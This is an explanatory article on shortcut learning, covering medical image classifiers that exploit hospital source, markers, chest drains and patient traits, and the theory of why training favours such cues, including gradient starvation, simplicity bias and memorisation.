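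Compton and colleagues also found that networks trained to detect disease contained enough information to identify an image's hospital almost perfectly, even for hospitals absent from their training. This doesn't show that the networks used that information in their diagnoses. Compton and colleagues cite earlier work in which even an untrained network tended to group images by scanner.

More recent designs still perform worse at new hospitals. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven convolutional networks on each of the same four collections. One network trained on PadChest had an average AUC of 0.944 on PadChest images and 0.646 on CheXpert. Another, trained on NIH images, fell only from 0.913 on those images to 0.895 on PadChest.

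Rafferty and Rajan also trained a network that identified the source of an image almost perfectly, but that doesn't show how much of the drop comes from using the source as a shortcut. The hospitals differ in their patients and in how they label disease, and two radiologists who checked a sample of the MIMIC and CheXpert labels disagreed with many of them.

Making a disease equally common at each hospital, as in the balanced cohort, removes the direct link between hospital and label. Compton and colleagues did this by discarding images, mostly of patients without the disease. Adding a second hospital's data had made the result worse in 47 cases. Balancing improved 45 of them, but only 33 of those ended up better than training on one hospital alone. Jabbour and colleagues doubt that the method would work with many hospitals, because researchers may not know in advance how common the disease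 is at each one, or may not have enough images to discard some.

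## Which other medical image models relied on cues that are not disease?

In the pneumonia study, the hospital predicted the label only imperfectly. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups trained networks on collections in which all the positive X-rays came from one source and all the negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the disease.

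DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a collection to see what networks learn from it. The positive images were 408 X-rays of 262 patients from GitHub-COVID, an online repository of pictures from scientific papers and websites. The negative images came from the NIH collection of 112,120 X-rays, which Zech and colleagues had also used. DeGrave and colleagues call this pairing of each label with its own source near worst-case confounding. On new images from the same two sources, a rule that used only the source of each image would have an AUC of 1.

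The researchers also assembled a second collection that seemed less open to shortcuts. Its 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images all came from the Valencia region of Spain, and one research team published both sets. However, the negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two sets date from different periods.

### Losing half the performance

DeGrave and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, the same design as the pneumonia detector, on the first collection. It did very well on new images from that collection but lost half of its performance on the Valencia images. The researchers don't define "half" in the preprint, but the sensible baseline is 0.5, the AUC of guessing. On that scale, a fall in AUC from 1 to 0.75 is a loss of half. The university's Allen School reported in a 2021 news article about the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*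 that accuracy fell by half, which sounds as if the network had been reduced to guessing.

Taking both classes from one region did not solve the problem. Networks trained on the Valencia images also did well on new Valencia images and poorly on the first collection.

Performance can drop at new hospitals for reasons other than shortcuts, and the researchers tested several. Complex networks might be especially prone to learning accidental patterns, so the team also trained AlexNet and a simple linear classifier that used fixed features from an ImageNet network. Neither reduced the drop, nor did training a network to detect only COVID-19 instead of COVID-19 and 14 other conditions at once.

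The label might also mean different things in the two collections. X-rays printed in journals probably show obvious disease. The Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient can have a normal X-ray. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

These checks don't rule out that a network learned real signs of disease but missed them at a new hospital because the scanners there make lungs look different. Experiments in which the researchers edited the X-rays give more direct evidence of shortcuts.

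### Swapping the letter in the corner

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. In some X-rays they highlighted the lungs, and in others side markers, the corners of the picture or arrows that appeared only in the GitHub images. To test the side markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between one positive and one negative image. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size.

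They measured the effect in log odds, the natural logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is the network's estimated probability of COVID-19. Putting the positive image's marker on the negative image raised the log odds by 13.85, which multiplies the odds of COVID-19 by about a million. Only 4 of the 1,000 random patches raised them more. Putting the negative image's marker on the positive image lowered the log odds by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. None of the random patches had as large an effect.

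The network also responded to the patient's position. Shoulders tended to appear at the top edge of positive images and slightly lower in negative ones. When the researchers moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about 700-fold, and again only 4 of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect. These results come from single images, so they show that the network responded to markers and position, but not how often either cue determined its prediction.

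DeGrave and colleagues also trained an image generator to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. It changed how opaque the lungs were, as real disease does, but it also changed the side markers and image edges. The classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the new class. Since the generator changed lungs and markers together, this result doesn't show how much each contributed to the classifications.

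### Shortcuts that work at other hospitals

An external test can miss other cues besides signs of a portable scanner, because some of them carry over to new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks that had learned to recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, could also do so at other hospitals. They also found the same difference in patient position between positive and negative images in both collections.

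If a disease is more common in men everywhere, a network can beat chance at any hospital just by recognising men. DeGrave gave the Allen School a similar example of a system that recognises an elderly patient and infers a higher risk of COVID-19. He said such a shortcut is "not wrong per se", but a doctor would expect the result to reflect signs of disease in the image.

The preprint concludes that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. Half of the performance disappeared at new hospitals, and the researchers infer that some of the rest must have come from cues unrelated to the disease that carry over between hospitals. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of the remaining half depended on such cues. Some of the lost half may also reflect real signs of disease that the networks failed to detect in unfamiliar images.

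### Cropping to the lungs

Cropping X-rays might stop a network from relying on markers and corners. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) cropped each X-ray to a rectangle around the lungs before training a network to tell COVID-19 from other kinds of pneumonia. They compared its AUC on new images from the training sources with its AUC on images from other sources.

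| COVID-19 images in training | Other pneumonia images in training | AUC, same sources | AUC, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hannover, Germany | NIH, United States | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Valencia, Spain | Valencia, Spain | 0.96 | 0.63 |

An AUC of 0.38 is worse than guessing, so what the first network had learned pointed to the wrong class more often than the right one. The perfect score on familiar sources is suspicious too, because probably no one could tell the two diseases apart perfectly from the state of the lungs. The second network did better on unfamiliar sources, but its margin above chance (an AUC of 0.5) still fell by about 70%.

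Cropping evidently did not remove every shortcut, which fits the earlier finding that even the centre of an X-ray reveals its source. It may still be worthwhile, since Sourget and colleagues report that a later method by Aslani and colleagues improved COVID-19 detection with the help of lung cropping.

Cropping also doesn't help when the patients differ. Ben Ahmed and colleagues list a dozen COVID-19 studies whose comparison X-rays came from children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were over 40 on average. A network could separate these groups by rib cage size, but Ben Ahmed and colleagues didn't test whether those networks had done so.

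They also suspect that some cues carried over between their sources. The network trained on Valencia's COVID-19 images recognised 88% of the COVID-19 cases from a hospital in Arkansas, compared with 68% for the one trained on Hannover's. However, all the Arkansas images were positive, so a network could also score higher by labelling more images positive.

### The tube that treats a collapsed lung

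Medical treatment leaves cues that have a similar meaning in every hospital. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets out the air between the lung and the chest wall. The tube is visible on later X-rays and shows that someone has already diagnosed the condition.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined how well a network trained on the NIH images detected pneumothorax. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases showed no chest drain. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was visible, and 80% had one. The network's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without, so it was worse at finding untreated patients, for whom the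 condition can be life-threatening.

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with networks trained on Stanford's CheXpert collection. Each test set had 300 images with a pneumothorax and 300 without. In the mixed set, half of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. The table gives the AUC in both studies, with the original NIH result in the first row.

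| Training images | Test images | Mixed cases | Only cases with a drain | Only cases without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | NIH | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| CheXpert | CheXpert | 0.810 | 0.847 | 0.767 |
| CheXpert | NIH | 0.744 | 0.811 | 0.655 |

The comparisons in the first row probably used somewhat different images. If the network had ranked both kinds of case against the same negative images, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the other two, which is 0.91 rather than 0.87.

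Because none of the negative images in the CheXpert experiment showed a drain, a rule based only on drains would have scored a perfect 1 on the cases with a drain. The network scored only 0.847, so it seems to have used the drain as one cue among several. Training on six times as many images reduced the gap between cases with and without a drain only from 10 to 8 points.

The CheXpert network did worse overall at the NIH, and the gap between cases with and without a drain widened to 16 points. If most pneumothorax patients in an external test had drains, the test would overstate how well the network detects pneumothorax, because the network could still rely on the drain.

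These comparisons don't fully prove that the networks used the drain, since a pneumothorax that needs a drain may also be easier to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found more direct evidence that a network was more confident of a pneumothorax when a drain was present, both in patients labelled with a pneumothorax and in those without the label. Some patients without the label may have had a pneumothorax that the drain had already cured, but the drain still pushed the network towards the wrong answer for them.

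Networks may also use pacemakers as a cue for enlarged hearts. Sourget and colleagues found an X-ray in which both the pacemaker and the heart itself contributed to a network's diagnosis of an enlarged heart. This evidence comes from maps of individual images and is weaker than the comparison of whole groups with and without drains.

### Ink on the skin and letters on mammograms

Surgeons and dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with ink. A 2019 study by Winkler and colleagues, cited by Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, found that adding such markings to close-up pictures of skin can change a network's answer. Like the marker swap in the COVID-19 study, this edit leaves the patient's tissue unchanged, so any change in the output must come from the added markings.

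Mammograms carry letters that show the side and angle of the view. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) describes a network trained on images that contained these letters but no breast. The network predicted cancer with an AUC of 0.691 (0.644–0.736).

The letters probably predict cancer because they differ between clinics or machines with different numbers of cancers. The test set contained 102 cancers in 11,593 American examinations (0.9%) and 590 cancers in 1,880 British ones (31%). Counting pairs as in the pneumonia study gives an AUC of about 0.88 for a rule that uses only the country.

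A network trained on complete images from both countries showed the same pattern as the pneumonia network. Its AUC was 0.945 on the combined test set but 0.838 on the American examinations and 0.892 on the British ones. Sampling cancers equally from the two countries during training reduced the problem.

The reason for an examination can also be a cue. Screening covers women without symptoms, while a diagnostic examination usually follows up a suspicion, so cancer is more common among women who have diagnostic examinations. One network's AUC was 0.903 on both kinds of examination together but about 0.86 on each kind alone, so some of the combined score came from telling the two kinds apart.

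### Knees that predict beer drinking

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) had networks predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, though no medical feature should reveal either. The networks reached an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, the researchers used more than 25,000 images from a large American study of arthritis and ruled out chance as the explanation.

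A network that predicts beer drinking from knee X-rays most likely relies on where and when each X-ray was taken. In a related study, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a network that identified the clinical centre from a knee X-ray with over 95% accuracy. If people near one centre drink less beer than people near another, a network can predict beer drinking better than chance just by recognising the centre. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* lists differences in equipment and the centres' own markers as possible cues, and reports that a network could also learn the year of an X-ray.

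Attempts to remove these cues had little success. When the researchers blocked one, the network learned another that it had previously ignored. Some cues may also come from the knee itself rather than the equipment, because beer drinking varies with sex and age, and both affect how a knee looks.

An AUC of 0.73 is modest, but the joint pneumonia network scored the same among NIH patients. An AUC of this size therefore can't show by itself that an image contains medical information about the label. Doctors have independent reasons to expect signs of pneumonia in the lungs, but there is no such support when a network appears to discover a new link between X-rays and some disease. Dartmouth Health quotes Hill as saying that the burden of proof "just goes way up" in such cases.

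### What age and sex can predict

*RoentMod*, a 2026 paper on editing chest X-rays, lists patients' age, sex and body size among the well-established causes of shortcuts. Networks can estimate all three from an X-ray, and these traits can be correlated with the condition being diagnosed. An enlarged heart, for example, is more common in older people.

Sourget and colleagues measured how far such information goes without any image. They gave a simple statistical model only the patient's year of birth, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. For patients in PadChest, the Spanish collection, it had these AUCs:

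| Condition | AUC without an image |
|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.77 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.72 |
| Partly collapsed lung tissue | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.70 |
| Pneumonia | 0.60 |

A network that recognised these three facts from the image could reach the same scores without detecting any disease. Age and sex, the two patient traits, might give lower scores without the beam direction. The beam direction often reflects how ill someone is, because technicians usually take front-to-back images of patients who can't stand.

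The table shows what networks could gain from such cues, not that they use them. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, a network did rely on age after the researchers had linked age to heart failure in the training images. In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues studied the recognition of patients' race from medical images, but a network that can recognise race doesn't necessarily use it in diagnosis.

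Age is also a harder case than a metal token, because it is a real risk factor that doctors take into account. The objection to a network using it is that a doctor who already knows the patient's age may mistake the network's output for independent evidence from the lungs and so count age twice.

### Hiding the organ

In a more general test, researchers hide the part of the image that doctors would use and check whether the network still works, so they don't have to guess the cue. Sourget and colleagues did this by training networks with the lungs covered. Those networks beat even the model given only age, sex and beam direction, so they must have used information beyond those three.

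In Sourget and colleagues' preprint, a network trained on complete images detected fluid around the lungs with an AUC of 0.86 when the researchers removed the lungs from the test images. When they removed everything except the lungs, its AUC was 0.47, about the same as guessing. Leaving a whole rectangle around the lungs visible raised it to 0.91.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fluid collects between the lungs and the chest wall. A mask that follows the outline of the lungs may leave some of the fluid visible, and a picture of the lungs alone may leave it out. The heart also lies outside such a mask, so an enlarged heart can remain visible. The result for pneumonia is better evidence because pneumonia affects the lungs themselves. As the researchers enlarged the mask, a network trained on complete images stayed above chance for pneumonia until the mask covered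 the entire picture.

By contrast, networks that detect glaucoma in photographs of the back of the eye apparently needed the same part of the image that doctors use. This is the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye. Sourget and colleagues trained the networks on Chákṣu, a set of 1,345 photographs from India. The AUC was 0.68 with complete photographs, 0.78 with only the disc visible and 0.58 with the disc removed. It fell to 0.44 when they covered a full rectangle around the disc.

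The networks may still have relied on the disc's overall size, whereas doctors judge the proportions within it. When the researchers enlarged the visible area in the images of only one class, the AUC of the network trained on discs alone rose to 1.00 at the smallest enlargement they tried. But enlarging the cut-out also reveals a ring of tissue that was absent from the network's training images, and the network may have responded to that ring instead. Disc size varies between populations, so a network that relied on it could do worse for some groups of patients.

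An earlier study by Hemelings and colleagues, which Sourget and colleagues cite, reported that networks detected glaucoma well even without the optic disc. The networks may have used a shortcut, or glaucoma may leave real signs elsewhere in the eye. Masking an organ can show that a network works without it, but researchers need other evidence to decide whether the remaining cues are medically irrelevant.

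### Models that write reports

Newer vision-language models write a radiology report instead of giving a score for each disease. Researchers usually judge them by how closely their reports match those of doctors. A model can do well on this measure by mentioning findings that are often present.

Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues (2026), in *SHOVIR*, tested eight such models on two collections of chest X-rays with boxes marking each finding. They covered selected boxes and compared the new reports with those for the complete images. They counted it as a direct shortcut when a model still reported a finding they had covered, and as a contextual shortcut when it stopped reporting a visible finding because they had covered other diseases in the image.

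Both the model and the collection affected how often shortcuts occurred. The models that wrote the best reports on complete images did not necessarily rely most on the marked evidence, so fluent and mostly correct reports do not reliably show what a model uses.

The test shows that a model relies on the wrong region more clearly than it shows which cue the model used. A model that reports a covered pneumothorax may have used a chest drain or a real sign that extends beyond the box, or it may tend to mention pneumothorax regardless of the image. Similarly, the earlier probes of MedCLIP could not separate scanner noise from a letter in the corner. Contextual shortcuts are also ambiguous because diseases can occur together for medical reasons. For example, a radiologist who finds an enlarged heart will look more carefully for fluid around the lungs.

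## Why does training favour a shortcut over the intended feature?

Sometimes the shortcut predicts the training labels better than the intended feature does. Colored MNIST, a common test for shortcuts, consists of handwritten digits that a network has to sort into 0–4 and 5–9. A quarter of the images are deliberately mislabelled, so a network that recognises every digit perfectly is right only 75% of the time. The digits are also red or green, and the colour matches the label in 80–90% of the training images, so the best rule for these images is to go by colour. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) reports that a network trained on them in the standard way was 23.7% accurate when the link between colour and label was reversed. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, for a type of regression, relying on a spurious cue can reduce the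 error on test data from the same distribution as the training data.

Networks use shortcuts even when the intended feature predicts the label better. In Waterbirds, a widely used benchmark, researchers pasted cut-out birds onto pictures of land or water. The background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images, while the bird identifies the type almost every time. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) reports that a network with standard training was right on 97.3% of test images on average, but on only 72.6% for the combination of bird type and background where it did worst.

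### A model with two features

A model small enough to work out by hand shows how this can start. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1, and let the cue *a* equal *y* with probability *p*. The input consists of two numbers, b_c·*y* for the intended (or "core") feature and b_s·*a* for the shortcut cue, where b_c and b_s are the strengths of the two signals. The model gives each feature a weight and adds up the results:

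score = w_c·b_c·*y* + w_s·b_s·*a*

The model answers +1 when its score is positive. The intended feature is always right, and the cue is wrong on a fraction 1 − *p* of the images, which are called counterexamples.

Training starts with both weights at zero and minimises the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−*y*·score)), averaged over all images. At the start, every image pulls equally hard on the weights. For the intended feature, all the pulls go in the same direction. For the cue, a fraction *p* pulls one way and 1 − *p* the other, which leaves 2*p* − 1. With a learning rate η, the weights after one step are

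w_c = (η/2)·b_c and w_s = (η/2)·b_s·(2*p* − 1)

On a counterexample the two features point in opposite directions, so

*y*·score = (η/2)·[b_c² − b_s²·(2*p* − 1)]

The model gets the counterexample wrong if this is negative, which happens when b_s²(2*p* − 1) is greater than b_c². The strengths are squared because each counts twice, once when the step sets the weight and again when the weight multiplies the input.

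Suppose b_c = 1, b_s = 1.2 and *p* = 0.95. Then b_s²(2*p* − 1) is 1.44 × 0.9 = 1.296, which exceeds 1, so after one step the model misclassifies every counterexample, even though the intended feature is always correct. A shortcut exactly as strong as the intended feature would not cause these errors, because 0.9 is less than 1, but one about 5.5% stronger would.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, proved that the same condition governs the early training of extremely wide networks on a simplified type of data. They also trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. For landbirds on land, the largest group, the network's scores for the background alone rose much faster than its scores for the bird alone. However, their theorem covers only an initial period of training, and the two-feature model behaves differently if training continues.

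Once the model classifies most images correctly, those images contribute less to the gradient, and the counterexamples contribute relatively more. With the numbers above and a learning rate of 0.1, the model starts to classify the counterexamples correctly after about 80 steps. The cue's contribution to the score then levels off at ½·ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), or 1.47, while the intended feature's contribution keeps growing, so in the limit the cue no longer matters. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that the classifier in this limit has the widest margin between the classes and does not use the cue whenever counterexamples exist. Training approaches this limit slowly, because the intended feature's contribution grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Halving the cue's relative weight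 therefore means squaring the number of steps.

If *p* = 1, no training image contradicts the shortcut, so every image pulls the weights in the same direction throughout training, and the weights stay in the proportion b_c to b_s. When the features conflict on a later test, the stronger one determines the prediction. The COVID-19 networks whose positive and negative training X-rays came from different sources were in this situation.

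### Memorising the exceptions

In the two-feature model, the counterexamples eventually force the intended feature to dominate. A large deep network can instead memorise each counterexample by linking the correct label to details found in no other photograph, such as a particular arrangement of leaves. Once no training errors remain, further training does little to change the rule the network uses for other images.

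Bayat and colleagues isolated this effect by adding random noise to a similar linear model. The cue matched the label in 90% of training examples and was five times as strong as the intended feature. Without noise, the model first used the cue and later switched to the intended feature. With noise that differed between examples, it memorised the examples where the cue was wrong and never switched. They also proved that, with enough noise dimensions and a strong enough cue, such a model labels practically every new example by the cue, even if the cue matches the label in only slightly more than half of the training examples. The proof applies to a linear model as the training set grows without limit, so it identifies a possible cause but does not measure how often deep networks fail this way.

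Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, found the same pattern in another linear task where the intended feature predicted the label perfectly. Their model used the shortcut for the examples where it worked and overfitted the rest. The final training loss was about one billionth, so training had not simply stalled partway.

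Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found in two image datasets that making a network much larger than it needs to be can improve its average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on minority groups. They attribute this to training, which tends to find solutions that memorise fewer examples. A network that relies on the shortcut has to memorise only the images where the shortcut gives the wrong label. This can explain why a network would favour the shortcut when the intended feature is noisy and leaves many exceptions of its own, but not when the intended feature is always right, since that feature would leave nothing to memorise.

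### Gradient starvation

After the network learns the shortcut, images that fit it contribute little to learning the intended feature. With the logistic loss, each image's effect on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^(*y*·score)), which is 0.5 at the start of training. Once the shortcut alone gives an image a score of 5 in the right direction, this factor is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. The network then learns almost nothing from the image, even if it shows the bird clearly. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and describes how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

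Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate this preference for shortcuts with points on a plane. They trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes that lay along interlocking curves, and it learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then moved the classes slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the data. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

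"Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks" says that one feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the network's response to the second at the end of training. The paper proves that this happens when two features of unequal strength are coupled, meaning that the same images contain both. The proof assumes two classes, weak coupling and a network so wide that its internal features hardly change during training (the neural tangent kernel regime). The width assumption makes the mathematics manageable, but it leaves out the learning of new features, which is a large part of what real networks do.

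Pezeshki and colleagues tested this explanation in ordinary networks by adding a penalty for large scores, which stops the cue from making the network so confident that the other images no longer influence training. On Colored MNIST with the colours reversed, the penalty raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. The network with the penalty still used colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the misleading colour, it scored 9.4%, the same as the network without the penalty. But it had also learned the shapes of the digits, and these outweighed the colour.

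The penalty also helped a ResNet-50 classify hair colour in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which only 1,387 of the 162,000 training images show blond men. Standard training gave 94.6% average accuracy but 40.4% worst-group accuracy, and the penalty raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2%. Both experiments needed careful tuning. For Colored MNIST, the researchers chose the settings using the shifted test, so the result shows that the network could learn the digits, but not that a developer without such a test would have found the right settings.

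Starvation can help if the dominant feature also works on new images, because failing to learn the weaker features can protect the network from overfitting.

### Predictivity and availability

This explanation depends on the cue being "strong", which in the two-feature model just meant a larger number. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) investigates what strength means in practice by separating two properties that Pezeshki and colleagues had combined. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input.

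To vary the two independently, they generated artificial data. Each example has a shortcut value z_s and a core value z_c, drawn from bell curves centred on +μ for one class and −μ for the other. A larger μ means less overlap between the classes, so it sets the predictivity: μ = 1.28 makes the sign of the value match the label 90% of the time, and μ = 1.04 makes it match 85% of the time. The network doesn't receive these two values directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

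*x* = α_s·z_s·**w**_s + α_c·z_c·**w**_c

where **w**_s and **w**_c are random directions and the factors α set the availability. Doubling α_s makes the shortcut twice as prominent in the input without making it any more informative.

After training, the researchers tested each network on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c. They calculated

reliance = agreement with a shortcut-only rule − agreement with a core-only rule

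shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best possible classifier

Agreement is 1 if the network always gives the same answer as the rule and 0 if the two are unrelated. The subtraction in the second line matters because even the best classifier makes some use of a feature that is right 85% of the time.

When both features had a predictivity of 90%, networks relied more on the more available one. Hermann and colleagues report that a network can even prefer the less predictive feature if that feature is amplified enough. A shortcut with 85% predictivity, amplified 64 times relative to a core feature with 90%, was enough to produce a bias. But a positive bias does not necessarily mean that the network usually follows the shortcut. At these settings, the best classifier sides with the core feature on about 84% of the grid points where the two features disagree, a reliance of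 roughly −0.67, so a network would need a bias above 0.67 to side with the shortcut on most of them.

The bias grew with the number of layers and was larger in networks with a nonlinear step between layers, which nearly all practical networks have, than in purely linear ones. The accompanying theory gives a reason. In the kernel regime, a linear network's output is equally sensitive to both features however much one is amplified. With ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, the output is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product α·μ, so availability can make up for low predictivity.

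This can be reconciled with the two-feature model, which favoured the stronger cue even though it is linear. In that model, the stronger cue's advantage was temporary if the data contained counterexamples, and it lasted only when the data gave no reason to choose between the features. In Hermann's data both features are noisy, so there is a single best linear rule. A linear model can reach that rule however the features are scaled, because it can give a feature that is 64 times as large 1/64 of the weight.

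The theory for ReLU networks assumes two layers, unlimited width and very little spread within each class, and it uses an approximate formula for the kernel. The two sensitivities also differ only from the ninth derivative onward. The theorem therefore gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size, for which the experiments are better evidence.

### Size as availability

Hermann and colleagues then put the same two features into pictures. Each picture showed a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape carried one of the features. When the two colours were equally predictive, a ResNet-18 relied more on the circle as the circle got larger. When the circle had four times the area of the square, the bias towards the circle remained even if its colour was less predictive than the square's.

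This suggests one reason networks use backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does. To test this, the researchers trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time. The networks relied on the background more than a statistically optimal classifier would. Removing patches of the background, turning it grey or enlarging the bird made the networks more accurate on birds in front of the wrong background. Enlarging the bird also makes it easier to see, but the other two changes affect only the background, so they are better evidence that the background's availability matters. Texture may have a similar advantage, since it covers most of an object's surface and survives random cropping.

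### Simple features first

A feature can also be highly available because the rule for using it is simple. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. If all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, the boundary needs one piece. If the classes alternate in seven slabs along a line, it needs six. A network with a simplicity bias uses the feature that needs fewer pieces.

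The bias can be so strong that networks ignore a second useful feature entirely. Shah and colleagues trained four standard networks, including ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, on images that stacked a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph. One class always combined a zero with a car, and the other a one with a truck. The networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Shuffling the photographs among the images did not change their answers, although GoogLeNet could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

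In that experiment the simple feature was also at least as predictive as the complex one. A second experiment removed this advantage. The simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each of many seven-slab features could predict all of them. Fully connected networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same networks learned the slabs and reached 100%, so they had enough data and capacity to learn them. Most of the networks that used the simple feature were right on more than 99% of the training data. The feature alone could get them only to 95%, so they must have memorised most of the exceptions.

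Shah and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer learns a linear feature and almost ignores a three-slab feature that is just as predictive. The theorem covers a particular artificial dataset and only a few large training steps. Applying the idea to photographs is harder because there is no agreed way to count the pieces needed to recognise a cow. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that the early studies used partly artificial images because there was no general definition of a feature. Without one, researchers can easily call a feature simple only because a network used it.

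### A proof without the kernel shortcut

Most of these theorems assume that a network's internal features barely change. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved a result for a two-layer ReLU network that learns its own features. Each input is a list of *d* values, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR), so neither value alone helps predict it. The third value is the cue, which matches the label in all but a small fraction of examples. The remaining values are noise.

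Early in training, the parts of the network that respond to the cue and to the XOR pattern both grow exponentially. The cue has a head start on the order of √*d* because it is informative on its own. Once the cue part classifies most examples correctly and confidently, the gradients shrink and the XOR part stays close to its starting size. This is gradient starvation in a network without the kernel assumption. As *d* increases, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that fit the cue and 0% on counterexamples, even when the training data would be enough to learn XOR if the cue were absent.

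The network in this proof receives new examples at every step, so it can't memorise any of them. Training can therefore favour a shortcut without memorisation, at least for a while. The theorem covers a limited number of steps and requires the share of counterexamples to shrink towards zero as *d* grows.

That last condition matters. In simulations with *d* = 100, the XOR part stayed suppressed when 10% of the examples were counterexamples. With a larger share, some neurons learned XOR after about 500 steps while others kept the cue. The final network contained both features, as methods that retrain only the last layer require.

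### Shortcuts as leading eigenfunctions

Another approach from 2026 explains why some features are learned faster by splitting a network's output into independent parts. In the kernel regime with a squared-error loss, these parts are the eigenfunctions of the kernel, and each has an eigenvalue λ that sets its speed:

remaining error after time *t* = initial error × e^(−ηλ*t*)

If one part has ten times the eigenvalue of another, its error falls to 1% of its starting value while the other's is still at 63%. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) showed in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that in a linear network, the parts with the largest eigenvalues correspond to the largest clusters in the data. If most training images are landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, these clusters determine what the network learns first.

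Lim and colleagues also found that the large clusters keep their greater influence after training, provided the images within each cluster vary enough. In a small simulation with very compact clusters, the final boundary did not depend on cluster size. They therefore call Hermann and colleagues' assumption that classes have little spread "somewhat risky". But spread also makes the intended feature less reliable, so part of the lasting influence may be the sensible use of a cue that adds information, as with the colours in Colored MNIST.

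Puli and colleagues attribute shortcut learning to standard training's tendency to find the boundary with the widest margin. A penalty on large scores counteracts this tendency, but Lim and colleagues showed that a very strong version of the penalty leads a linear network to the same boundary as squared-error training. That boundary can still favour the shortcut, so the margin can't be the only cause.

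Researchers trained a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA to test whether the theory extends to real networks. The shortcut labels aligned better with the leading eigenfunctions than the true labels did. But the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels based on the network's predictions on the test set. Labels chosen this way are likely to match whatever the network learns most easily, so the result is consistent with the theory but doesn't test it strongly.

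### The optimiser changes the outcome

If networks learn shortcuts because some features grow faster than others during training, changing how the weights are updated should change the result. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes each weight in proportion to how strongly it affects the error. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares the two on handwritten digits with a coloured patch of 2 by 2 pixels in the corner, red for zeros and green for ones and twos. When the colours were swapped in the test, a two-layer network trained with SGD was 66.6% accurate, and one trained with Adam was 86% accurate.

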